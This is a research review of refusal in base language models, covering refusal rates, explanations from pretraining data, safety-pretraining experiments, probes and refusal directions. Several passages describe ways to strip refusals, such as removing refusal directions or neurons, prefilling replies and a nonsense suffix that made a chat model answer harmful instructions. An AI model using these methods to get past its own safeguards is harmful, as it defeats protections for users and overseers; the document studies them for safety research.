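A vector that only promotes the word "Certainly" would make it more likely for both questions and so fail the test. In a base model, the harmfulness direction might change the answers to the questions without causing any refusals, which would be strong evidence that the model learned to judge harmfulness in pretraining but did not learn to refuse. Base models may not follow the instruction reliably, though a few worked examples in the prompt could help. Even Zhao and colleagues' chat models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request. The harmfulness and refusal vectors should have the same length and be applied to the same tokens, with random vectors as controls.

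The refusal measure should cover the whole response. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on harmful data, Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to an initial refusal. For 22 of them, the model went on to produce harmful content, but a score based on opening phrases would have counted the response as a refusal.

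## How often base models refuse, and why

Default refusal is the easiest of the four claims to test because testing it requires no access to a model's activations. Researchers give a base model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Reported refusal rates range from almost zero to 61%. Prompt format, scoring method and pretraining data all seem to contribute to this spread.

### The first measurements

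Kissane and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench through three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and through the chat model built from each. Qwen received its official chat template, Gemma a slightly edited one, and LLaMA 1 only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase. They also read responses by hand, since a response can avoid these phrases and still give no help. The averages over the three pairs of models were:

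| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48% | 3% |
| Chat models | 90% | 3% |

LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, so the other two base models must also have averaged nearly half. With 100 requests per model, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Kissane and colleagues also warn against reading much into the exact rates, because the rates depend on the prompt.

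The base models rarely refused harmless requests, and they refused harmful ones 16 times as often. A model that apologized at random would refuse both about equally often, so something in the harmful requests triggers the refusals. As with the probes, the trigger could be harm, topic or wording.

The models always wrote the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. The resulting refusal rate measures how often a refusal is the model's most likely opening, not how probable refusal is. Suppose a refusal opening has a probability of 15% and each of six helpful openings has 12%. Greedy decoding then produces a refusal every time, while random sampling would produce one in 15% of attempts. Greedy decoding can also understate the probability of refusal, because it never produces a refusal when one helpful opening is slightly more probable.

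The refusals also differed in style. Many from Qwen and Gemma closely resembled a chat model's. Refusal directions from the chat models could also raise or lower the refusal rates of both base models. LLaMA 1 usually gave short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 often gave incompetent refusals, in which it claimed to be unable or confused. Some of its other responses were poor, and sometimes it only repeated the instruction. Its different style may therefore reflect weaker capabilities as well as different training data.

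### Later models and other prompts

In a commenter's informal check, Pythia 12B, an open base model from the research group EleutherAI, refused every harmful request when given Vicuna's opening paragraph. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% and often wrote nonsense.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer base models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They looked for refusals in the first 150 characters of each response, after deleting any repetition of the prompt. For harmless requests, they used XSTest's 250 safe but alarming-sounding prompts.

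| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 13% | Not reported | Forum comment |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 1% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 0.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 5.2% | Yu and colleagues |

The gap between harmful and harmless requests appears in all three models with both figures. Llama 3 8B refused only 2 of the 250 XSTest prompts, so alarming words alone rarely make it refuse. Yu and colleagues also report refusal rates on BeaverTails of 48.04% for Llama 3 8B and 35.15% for Qwen2.5 7B. These are harder to interpret because an appendix lists 50 prompts, and neither percentage is possible with 50 prompts.

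Their third model is labeled Mistral 7B v0.1 and listed among the pretrained models, but they explain in their methods that they used the instruct version because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format. Its 36% refusal rate on HarmBench is therefore not evidence about base models.

Results for the same base model can differ greatly between studies. Zhang and colleagues found that 92.5% of base Llama 3 8B's responses to AdvBench were unsafe, while Yu and colleagues found 52.9% with the same benchmark and the same judge, Llama Guard 3. Prompt format is a likely cause, since one paragraph in the prompt changed Pythia's results, but neither group tested this.

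Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce these refusals. They gave every neuron in the feed-forward layers an on-off switch and left the weights unchanged. They then optimized the switches so that the selected neurons would reproduce written refusals and the remaining neurons would produce harmful answers. In each model the search selected under 1% of these neurons. Switching them off had a large effect on HarmBench:

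| Base model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, selected neurons off | Refusals, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 0.6% | 23% |

Removing the neurons found by the search raised the share of unsafe responses to 91% in Llama and 89% in Qwen. The base models' refusals therefore depend on components that researchers can find and disable. The result is less clear for Qwen, where removing the same number of random neurons also eliminated most refusals. Independent searches at one Llama checkpoint found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26% on average, so the search does not identify a unique refusal mechanism.

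### When the reply already starts with a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured harmful answers instead of refusals. They gave 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. They then repeated the test with the first words of the reply already filled in for the model to continue. The table shows the share of harmful responses from the base models.

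| Words already filled in | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no words filled in, the chat versions gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions. By this measure, filling in five words of apology made the base models about as safe as the chat models.

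In the first row, about 31% of Llama 2's responses and 15% of Gemma's were not harmful. These figures are upper limits on how often the base models fully refused, because some of those responses may have been irrelevant or incoherent. Both are well below the 48% that Kissane and colleagues found in other models. In a later note, based on correspondence with an author, Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with observing refusal in these two base models earlier.

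Qi and colleagues attribute the effect of the first words to a pattern in web text, where someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom goes on to give full instructions. The base model can therefore complete a refusal that has been started for it, but it seldom starts one itself. By contrast, Llama 2 7B Chat began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the same instructions. Qi and colleagues also compared the base and chat models' next-word probabilities along harmful answers, and found that the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens.

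The test provides little evidence about whether the base models recognize harm, because it used only harmful instructions. The same five words would probably also stop a base model from giving a pancake recipe. Recognizing harm matters when the model writes the opening words itself, because it then has to choose between refusing and helping.

### ChatGPT transcripts, instruction data and filtering

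One explanation for the refusals is that the pretraining data contains ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon posted its answers online, including its refusals. A model trained on later web text can learn that a reply labelled "Assistant" often begins with "As an AI language model, I cannot". Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are consistent with this explanation, since both were trained after ChatGPT's release and refuse in similar words.

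ChatGPT outputs in the pretraining data cannot explain LLaMA 1's refusals. More than 80% of its training data came from 2017 to 2020 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). Kissane and colleagues add that the smaller sources, such as books and code, are unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, also dates from 2020, and Llama 2's pretraining data end in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. All three models still refuse some harmful requests.

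ChatGPT transcripts in the training data are not enough to produce frequent refusal either. Base Gemma 7B has training data from 2023 but gave harmful responses to 85.4% of instructions, more than Llama 2, whose data is older. Contamination therefore explains how Qwen and Gemma word their refusals more convincingly than it explains why base models refuse at all.

Some developers also put instructions and answers directly into the pretraining data. For Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, Alibaba added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and text written by earlier Qwen models, according to its technical report. If the answers include refusals, the model learns to refuse during pretraining, much as it would during supervised fine-tuning. Qwen 1.5's training data are not public, but the base model can use the official chat template, which suggests that the data included similar material.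 This may be the best explanation for Qwen. It can't apply to LLaMA 1 unless the web pages in its training data happened to contain many such dialogues.

Filtering pretraining data could make a base model refuse more often, even if no refusals are added. Google reports that it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Suppose that among 100 web replies to harmful requests, 10 refuse, 40 help and 50 do neither. If a filter removes 30 of the helpful replies and nothing else, refusals rise from 10% to 14% of all replies. They also rise from 20% to 50% of replies that either refuse or help, so a model trained on the filtered text would learn that refusing is as common as helping.

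A commenter on the post proposed filtering as the main reason for the refusals, then withdrew the idea because LLaMA 1 refuses too. The first Gemma models are another reason to doubt it. Google states that it used the same filtering techniques for Gemma 2 as for Gemma 1, yet base Gemma 7B was the less safe of the two models that Qi and colleagues tested. Filtering may still contribute, since Gemma 1 might have been worse without it. Comparing released models can't settle this, because they differ in too many other ways.

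Developers can also change the refusal rate deliberately. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining data reduced the success rate of attacks on base models from 9.89% to between 1.01% and 2.92%.

### Ordinary apologies and predicted roles

People also turned down requests online long before ChatGPT. One of the post's authors suggested in the comments that base models refuse so often because phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common on the web. This explanation fits LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals especially well, because people who write such phrases usually don't know the answer, rather than objecting to the question.

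The base models refused only 3% of harmless requests, even though web users also say that they don't know how to repair a sink or file a tax return. A general habit of producing refusal phrases therefore can't fully explain the refusals. Something must also make these phrases more likely after harmful requests. Web text could contain such a link, because people may be less willing to answer questions about weapons, or less likely to know the answers. In either case, the model would be using a property of the request to predict the refusal phrases.

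Some evidence also suggests that Pythia doesn't simply copy refusals from its training data. Another commenter searched the Pile for Pythia's refusal wording and didn't find it, though the search was informal and could have missed paraphrases. If the wording is absent, Pythia combined patterns it had learned separately, such as polite apologies and assistants turning people away.

The remaining explanation, role prediction, concerns how the prompt brings out what the model has learned. A base model predicts what the speaker in a text would say next, and a reply labelled "Assistant" probably comes from a polite, law-abiding person or program. Let $k$ stand for a kind of speaker. The probability of a refusal is then

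$$P(\text{refuse}\mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k P(k\mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{refuse}\mid k,\ \text{request})$$

Suppose careful assistants refuse 60% of harmful requests and forum posters refuse 5%. If, given the prompt, the model assigns a 20% probability to the speaker being an assistant and 80% to a forum poster, it refuses with probability $0.2\times0.6 + 0.8\times0.05 = 0.16$. If an opening paragraph raises the probability of an assistant to 95%, the refusal probability rises to about 0.57 without any further training.

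The rise in Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100% is the most direct evidence for this account, but it lacks an important control, the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same assistant prompt. Many of the refusals under that prompt were incompetent, so without the control one can't tell whether Pythia was playing a careful assistant or one that fails at everything. A second check would be to replace "assistant" with a less scrupulous role, which should lower the refusal rate if the role prediction account is right.

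*Are base models aligned by default?*, an informal and unsigned experiment, did something similar with Qwen3 base models of five sizes. It presented 28 scenarios in which a user asks for help with something like fraud or harassment, and measured the models' probabilities for the next word after "I would choose to". In one scenario, the user wants an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords. The 14-billion-parameter model gave "refuse" a probability of 22% when the sentence began "As a moral person", 1% when it began "As an immoral person", and 11% with neither phrase.

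Across the scenarios, the larger models also leaned towards refusal when the prompt described no character. Of the probability given to verbs that the experiment classed as refusing or helping, refusing verbs received 4% in the smallest model and 76% in the largest. The classed verbs made up only about a fifth of the probability of the 20 most likely next words, so these percentages describe a small part of the output. The experiment also asked the models to state a choice, and a model that predicts "refuse" might still write the email when asked. The experiment illustrates how a named role shifts the prediction, but it offers little evidence about actual refusal rates.

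Role prediction is compatible with the other explanations, because the model must still have learned $P(\text{refuse}\mid k, \text{request})$ from text that shows assistants refusing harmful requests, or something similar. For Qwen the source could be instruction data, for Gemma 2 ChatGPT transcripts, and for LLaMA 1 and Pythia older text in which people decline to help. Role prediction combined with these sources would explain why the models refuse in different styles, although no experiment has yet separated the effects of the sources within one model.

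### Why "base" is not one kind of model

All of these are base models, since their developers released them before any post-training, but their pretraining data varies considerably. LLaMA 1 and Pythia learned mostly from web pages, books and code that people wrote before chat assistants were common. Gemma 2 learned from text that Google had filtered for safety, and Qwen2 learned from a mixture that included instructions and the output of other language models.

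Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post disagreed about whether the newer models should be called base models. One argued that a model trained on filtered text and instruction data is still only predicting the next word. Another agreed, but said "base model" usually implies training on text from the internet, not on private instruction examples or synthetic text. Kissane and colleagues acknowledged this as a limitation, since the training data of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 is largely unknown.

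On AdvBench, Yu and colleagues found that 52.9% of base Llama 3 8B's responses were unsafe, but only 7.5% of base Qwen2.5 7B's. By that measure, Qwen2.5 is close to a safety-trained model even before post-training. If its pretraining data contained refusals, a refusal direction in the model would reflect that data and would be weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary web text.

The older models are therefore better evidence on whether web text alone can teach refusal, and the newer ones on how much is left for post-training to do in current practice. Results from the older models suggest that web text can teach refusal, at a modest rate and often with the model claiming it is unable to help. Models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, allow a stricter test because researchers can search the data for refusals and compare them with the model's output. The few refusal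 rates measured so far are low, at 13% for Pythia 12B with a plain prompt and very low for OLMo 2 1B in Labunets's experiment. Those two models are also less capable than most of the others, so the low rates may be partly due to trouble following a conversation format.

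## Experiments that change pretraining data

Three studies trained their own models and varied the pretraining data, to avoid the uncontrolled differences between released base models. The models are small, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the studies mostly measure the text the models generate. Only one looks closely at how well the activations separate safe from harmful text.

### Filtering, rewriting and refusal dialogues

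Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the recipe of SmolLM2, a small open language model. Its pretraining text is a mixture of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic textbooks. They scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using classifiers that they checked against scores from GPT-4o-mini. They then changed the data in five ways:

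- **Filtering:** they kept only pages with a score of 0.
- **Rewriting:** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the harmful content. A page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- **Refusal dialogues:** pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why.
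- **Moral education:** the same dialogues became articles about why such acts are wrong.
- **Harmfulness tags:** a special warning token appeared at random positions in harmful passages, making up 5% of their length.

To test base models, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts for the models to complete. The attack success rate, the share of prompts for which a judge model finds the output harmful, was 44% for a base model with standard pretraining and 11% for one with the safety treatment.

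The individual components were compared later in training, after each model had been instruction-tuned with data that included refusal examples and then fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this often erodes refusal, so the comparison measures how much safety remains afterward. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above, except the second, which replaces the unfiltered text used in the first.

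| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + harmfulness tags | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe material if it has never seen any. A filter this strict probably also removes warnings, moderators' replies and refusals.

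Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with filtering alone. Adding refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5 points, and adding moral education by another 5.1. Moral education had the smallest effect of the three, although the paper credits it with the largest gain. The researchers added the components in a fixed order, so moral education might have had a larger effect if it had come first.

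The effect of the tags is harder to isolate. A model trained with tags only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with 8% for the model trained with tags in pretraining. But the second model was apparently also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. Compared with matching models without tags, adding tags in instruction tuning lowered the rate by about 9 points (from 38.8%), and adding them in pretraining lowered it by about 12 (from 20.0%). By this comparison, adding tags early has a modest advantage.

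Tags also allow decoding with SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half after which the model is most likely to produce the tag. Some of the tags' benefit may therefore come from the decoding method.

A model can have a low attack success rate without refusing. Maini and colleagues intended the tags to give safe and unsafe content distinct internal representations, but they measured only outputs when comparing components.

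### When safety text enters pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked at the activations directly. They used the same model size, recipe and safety data, with 600 billion tokens of pretraining, and varied when they introduced the safety data. One model received it from the start, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text, and a fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without harmfulness tags.

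They trained linear probes on the final layer's activations to distinguish web passages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled safe from those it had labelled unsafe. The earlier in pretraining the safety data was introduced, the higher the probes' AUC. The improvement was slight without tags but clear with them, and it persisted after instruction tuning. Probes on the first and thirteenth layers showed a similar trend but separated the passages less well.

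The experiment's design nearly guarantees part of this result. A tag is a harm label written into the text, placed using scores designed to match GPT-4o-mini's judgments. The probe also had to predict those judgments, so a model that learned to predict the tags during pretraining had effectively been trained on the probe's task. The smaller improvement without tags is better evidence that rewritten text and refusals alone sharpen the distinction.

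Starting earlier also exposes the model to more safety data. The model that began at 0% had safety data available for 2.5 times as many tokens as the one that began at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. Their reply answers the objection for behavior but not for the probe results, because separability did rise with earlier exposure. The study therefore doesn't show whether timing or quantity improved separability.

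With ordinary sampling, the most separable model was not the safest. The base models that received safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the fewest harmful completions, and the model trained only on safe text produced the most. With SafeBeam, the model trained on safety data from the start did best. A plausible explanation is that SafeBeam chooses words using the model's prediction of the tag, so it can make use of a clearer distinction in the activations, while ordinary sampling has no such step.

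The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn general language before safety data can have a lasting effect, but they did not test this. Differences in general ability are an unlikely explanation, since average scores on seven standard benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2% across the four models.

### The last 500 million tokens

A much smaller change to pretraining can affect refusal long after the data has gone by. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had read about 49 billion tokens. Each copy then read 500 million more tokens from a single source:

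- ordinary web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- discussions of norms and of how AI models should behave
- safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and then the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appeared in its first 300 characters. WildGuard, a classifier that labels responses by their meaning, gave the same result for 97% to 99% of responses.

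After SFT, the safety copy refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the web copy 89.5%, averaged over three benchmarks. They also scored about the same on general ability and following instructions. DPO then lowered refusal in both, but by different amounts:

| Benchmark | Refusal lost in DPO, web copy | Refusal lost in DPO, safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
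| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The DPO data rewarded helpfulness, so the loss of refusal was a side effect. A copy of the model trained without the extra pretraining lost more refusal, 37.8 points on average.

These figures are averages over three random seeds, which varied SFT, DPO and evaluation but not the extra pretraining, so they don't show how much two copies would differ after extra pretraining on the same kind of text. The six copies were not perfectly matched after SFT. No copy differed significantly from the safety copy in a pairwise test, but an overall test gave an F value of 3.3, which for six groups of three seeds corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. These differences were small compared with those after DPO, where F was 16.4.

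Refusal phrases in the text don't explain the protection, because the discussions of norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but didn't protect refusal consistently. Synthetic educational text that didn't focus on safety gave partial protection.

The safety text also preserved refusal better when it came last. A further experiment trained two copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the copy trained on it first.

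The safety copy also lost less refusal in reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. When they repeated the DPO experiment on Pythia 1B, the safety copy again lost less (10.5 points against 25.3), although those two copies were less well matched after SFT.

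The effect may not matter for a typical finished base model. The safety text reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, by 3.0 points (within the noise) after 504 billion, and by about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The researchers did not test an equal share of safety text at 4 trillion tokens, which would be about 40 billion tokens.

Lu and colleagues do not identify a mechanism. In a single-seed check, DPO changed the weights of the web and safety copies by almost the same amount, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. Projecting activations onto a refusal direction did not cleanly separate the two copies.

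Equal refusal rates can hide a difference in how firmly a model refuses, and an invented example shows how. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score exceeds 0. In the web copy, the scores for harmful requests average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and in the safety copy they average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.25. Both copies then refuse $\Phi(1.2)\approx 88.5\%$ of requests. If DPO lowers every score by 1, the rates become

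$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.2-1}{1}\right)\approx 57.9\%, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5-1}{1.25}\right)\approx 65.5\%$$

The web copy loses 30.6 points and the safety copy 23.0, close to the measured losses. This is only a possible explanation. A projection onto the refusal direction might have shown such a difference, but it didn't clearly do so.

The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse. The safety copy also more often refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the two copies' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by WildGuard. The result therefore doesn't show that the safety copy recognized harm better.

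### What these experiments say about ordinary web text

Together, the three studies show that changing pretraining text can affect how a model separates harmful from safe content and how well its refusals survive later training. They don't show that ordinary web text has either effect, because the researchers chose or wrote the added text for the purpose. That text included warning tags that don't exist on the web and thousands of polite refusals with explanations.

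The control models also don't show how well a model trained on unfiltered web text separates harmful from harmless text. Maini and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered text but measured only its outputs. Sam and colleagues measured separability with probes, but all four of their models began training on safe text or safety data.

The earlier experiment with OLMo 1B found that models trained on more toxic text detect toxicity better. It comes closer to ordinary pretraining because it varied the share of text that people really post online, but it concerns toxicity, not harmful requests. The more direct approach is to follow an ordinary pretraining run and see when the distinction between harmful and harmless requests appears.

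### When the distinction appears during pretraining

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, studied Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model with 360 public pretraining checkpoints. At every layer of every checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to separate toxic from non-toxic statements about minority groups. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. They also computed difference-in-means vectors from pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer AmberChat, the fine-tuned chat model. Moderate steering roughly halved its rate of toxic output with a negligible effect on perplexity. So, at least for toxicity, a direction computed before pretraining finished could influence the later chat model.

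Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints from early in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. Probes could separate sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral ones ("She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman") by step 1,000. Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed afterwards.

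A harder test used pairs in which only the context made an act right or wrong, such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Probes began to succeed on these pairs around step 5,000, which is roughly 10 billion tokens at about 2 million tokens per step, compared with roughly 2 billion for loaded words. A classifier that saw only individual words reached 63% on the harder pairs, so Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether probes carried over to kinds of sentence they had not seen. If harmful requests follow the same pattern, early probe results will mostly reflect vocabulary, and models will recognize what is being requested only later in pretraining.

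Probes for some distinctions keep improving much longer. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested how well probes could tell true short factual statements from false ones at different checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. With a million labelled examples, the AUC was 0.714 after 10,000 steps, 0.849 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.889 in the released base model. Probe accuracy for harmfulness might level off early, as it does for morally loaded words, or improve through most of pretraining, as it does for truth.

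No published study seems to have measured which of these happens for harmful requests in OLMo or Pythia. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared 13 late checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B with the trained refusal direction, but late checkpoints can't show when a distinction first appeared.

Wu and Wei already have most of what is needed for the measurement. They built a dataset of up to a million requests, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that shares as many words as possible. For example, "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" is paired with a request about stage money. They also balanced words across the pairs so that no single word would predict the label. A probe using all layers reached an AUC above 0.90 on these pairs for every Qwen2.5 base model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the OLMo 3 checkpoints, they tested probes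 for truth but have not reported any for harm.

The experiment would run the harm pairs through a series of checkpoints, starting with the untrained network at step 0. Most checkpoints would come from the first few thousand steps, when the moral probes changed fastest. Researchers would train a new probe at each checkpoint and also apply the final checkpoint's probe to earlier ones, to see when the direction used by the finished base model became established. Adding noise to the activations until the probe fails, as Reblitz-Richardson did, would show whether the separation keeps getting more robust after accuracy levels off. Comparing layers would require scaling the noise to the size of each layer's activations, because later layers have larger activations and otherwise look more robust than they are.

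Checkpoints can show when a model begins to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but not which text caused it. Finding the cause would require training pairs of small models on ordinary web text, with one model in each pair trained on all of it and the other on the same text without the warnings, moderators' replies and refusals that follow harmful requests. If both models separated the requests equally well, those responses would not be necessary, and the models could have learned the distinction from other text about harmful subjects. If only the first model did, its representation of harm would depend on those responses.

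## Moving refusal directions between base and post-trained models

Most of the evidence on whether refusal directions transfer between base and post-trained models comes from three groups. Each group ran a different test, and their numerical results are more consistent with one another than their conclusions are.

### Base activations along the chat model's direction

The earliest comparison is in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues ran samples of 128 harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of each prompt and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. The researchers inferred that the base model already has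 the representation and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result, because the direction came entirely from the chat model, with no fitting to the base model's activations. But the base models received only the instruction and a line break, with no label indicating that an assistant would answer next. The separation therefore probably reflects a property of the request more than any preparation to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their "refusal direction" may represent "harm" or "danger".

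The comparison also tested the direction at a different token from the one it came from. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the researchers' selection procedure picked a direction from the fifth-to-last token of the prompt, the first template token after the instruction, but in the appendix they measured activations at the added line break. A direction that still separates the prompts at a different token is fairly robust, but the change makes it harder to say that the base and chat models represent the same thing in the same place.

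Another experiment in the paper suggests that in a chat model the projection onto the refusal direction depends on more than the content of the request. Arditi and colleagues found a nonsense suffix that made Qwen 1.8B Chat answer harmful instructions. With this suffix, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

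This analysis covers one suffix and one chat model, and the researchers did not repeat it on the base model. If the suffix also suppressed the signal there, the heads that carry the signal would probably predate safety training.

### Chat and base directions in base models

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane and colleagues changed each base model's activations using two directions, one computed from the base model and one from its chat model. They computed each direction from 32 pairs of instructions.

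In the Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B base models, adding either the base or the chat refusal direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from an average of about half to above 88%. The models already refused many of these requests, but the directions also made them refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, which is stronger evidence that the directions cause refusal. The two directions produced slightly different wording but similar behavior. Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals of harmful requests. In these two models, the direction therefore passes both standard causal tests, addition and removal, before any post-training.

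Their third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Adding directions still produced refusals, but the base model's direction often produced incompetent refusals. Removing directions had no clear effect on the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, its chat version, removing Vicuna's own direction reduced refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. The researchers suggested that refusal in base LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction.

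So the study usually cited for reuse also contains a failure of forward transfer, in the oldest of its three models.

### The base direction in Tülu SFT and Llama 3.1 Instruct

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* focuses on forward transfer. Du and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with the Tülu 3 SFT model, which the Allen Institute trained from it, and Meta's Instruct model. For each model, they picked the most effective refusal direction from candidates at all layers and token positions. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models.

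They then tested each direction by adding it on 100 harmless requests and removing it on 100 harmful ones. The table gives the refusal scores. A direction that controls refusal should raise the scores in the first column towards 1 and lower those in the second towards 0.

| Model tested | Direction | Harmless requests, direction added | Harmful requests, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.01 | 0.21 |
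| Base | Base | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | None | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | SFT | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Base | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Instruct | None | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Instruct | SFT | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The result is clearest in the Instruct model, where the model's own direction controls refusal almost completely. The base direction causes few refusals when added and prevents few when removed. If chat training had only strengthened the base model's direction, the last row should look much more like the row for Instruct's own direction.

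The SFT model doesn't fit this account. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues treat this case as abnormal and suggest that the SFT model is inherently more prone to refuse, and so easier to push toward refusal. They add that the DPO stage of the Instruct model's training may have reduced this tendency.

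That may be right, but comparing these two models cannot test it. Meta trained its Instruct model and the Allen Institute trained its SFT model separately from the same base, on different supervised data, so the contrast between 0.85 and 0.08 reflects all the differences between the two developers' post-training. The Tülu and OLMo checkpoints allow a cleaner comparison because they follow a single model from stage to stage.

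A random vector of the same length would test the first half of the explanation. If it also made the SFT model refuse most harmless requests, the model would be easy to push into refusal, and the 0.85 would not be evidence of anything specific to the base direction. The paper's tables include no such control. On these numbers, the base direction is enough to cause refusal in the SFT model, so the general statement that the direction has "limited forward transferability" needs an exception for this case.

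Removing the base direction from the SFT model left the score at 0.99, but this is weak evidence about the base direction, because removing the SFT model's own direction lowered the score only to 0.79. Oddly, removing the SFT direction from the Instruct model had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 0.98 to 0.36. The SFT model may spread refusal over several directions, so that removing one leaves the others in place.

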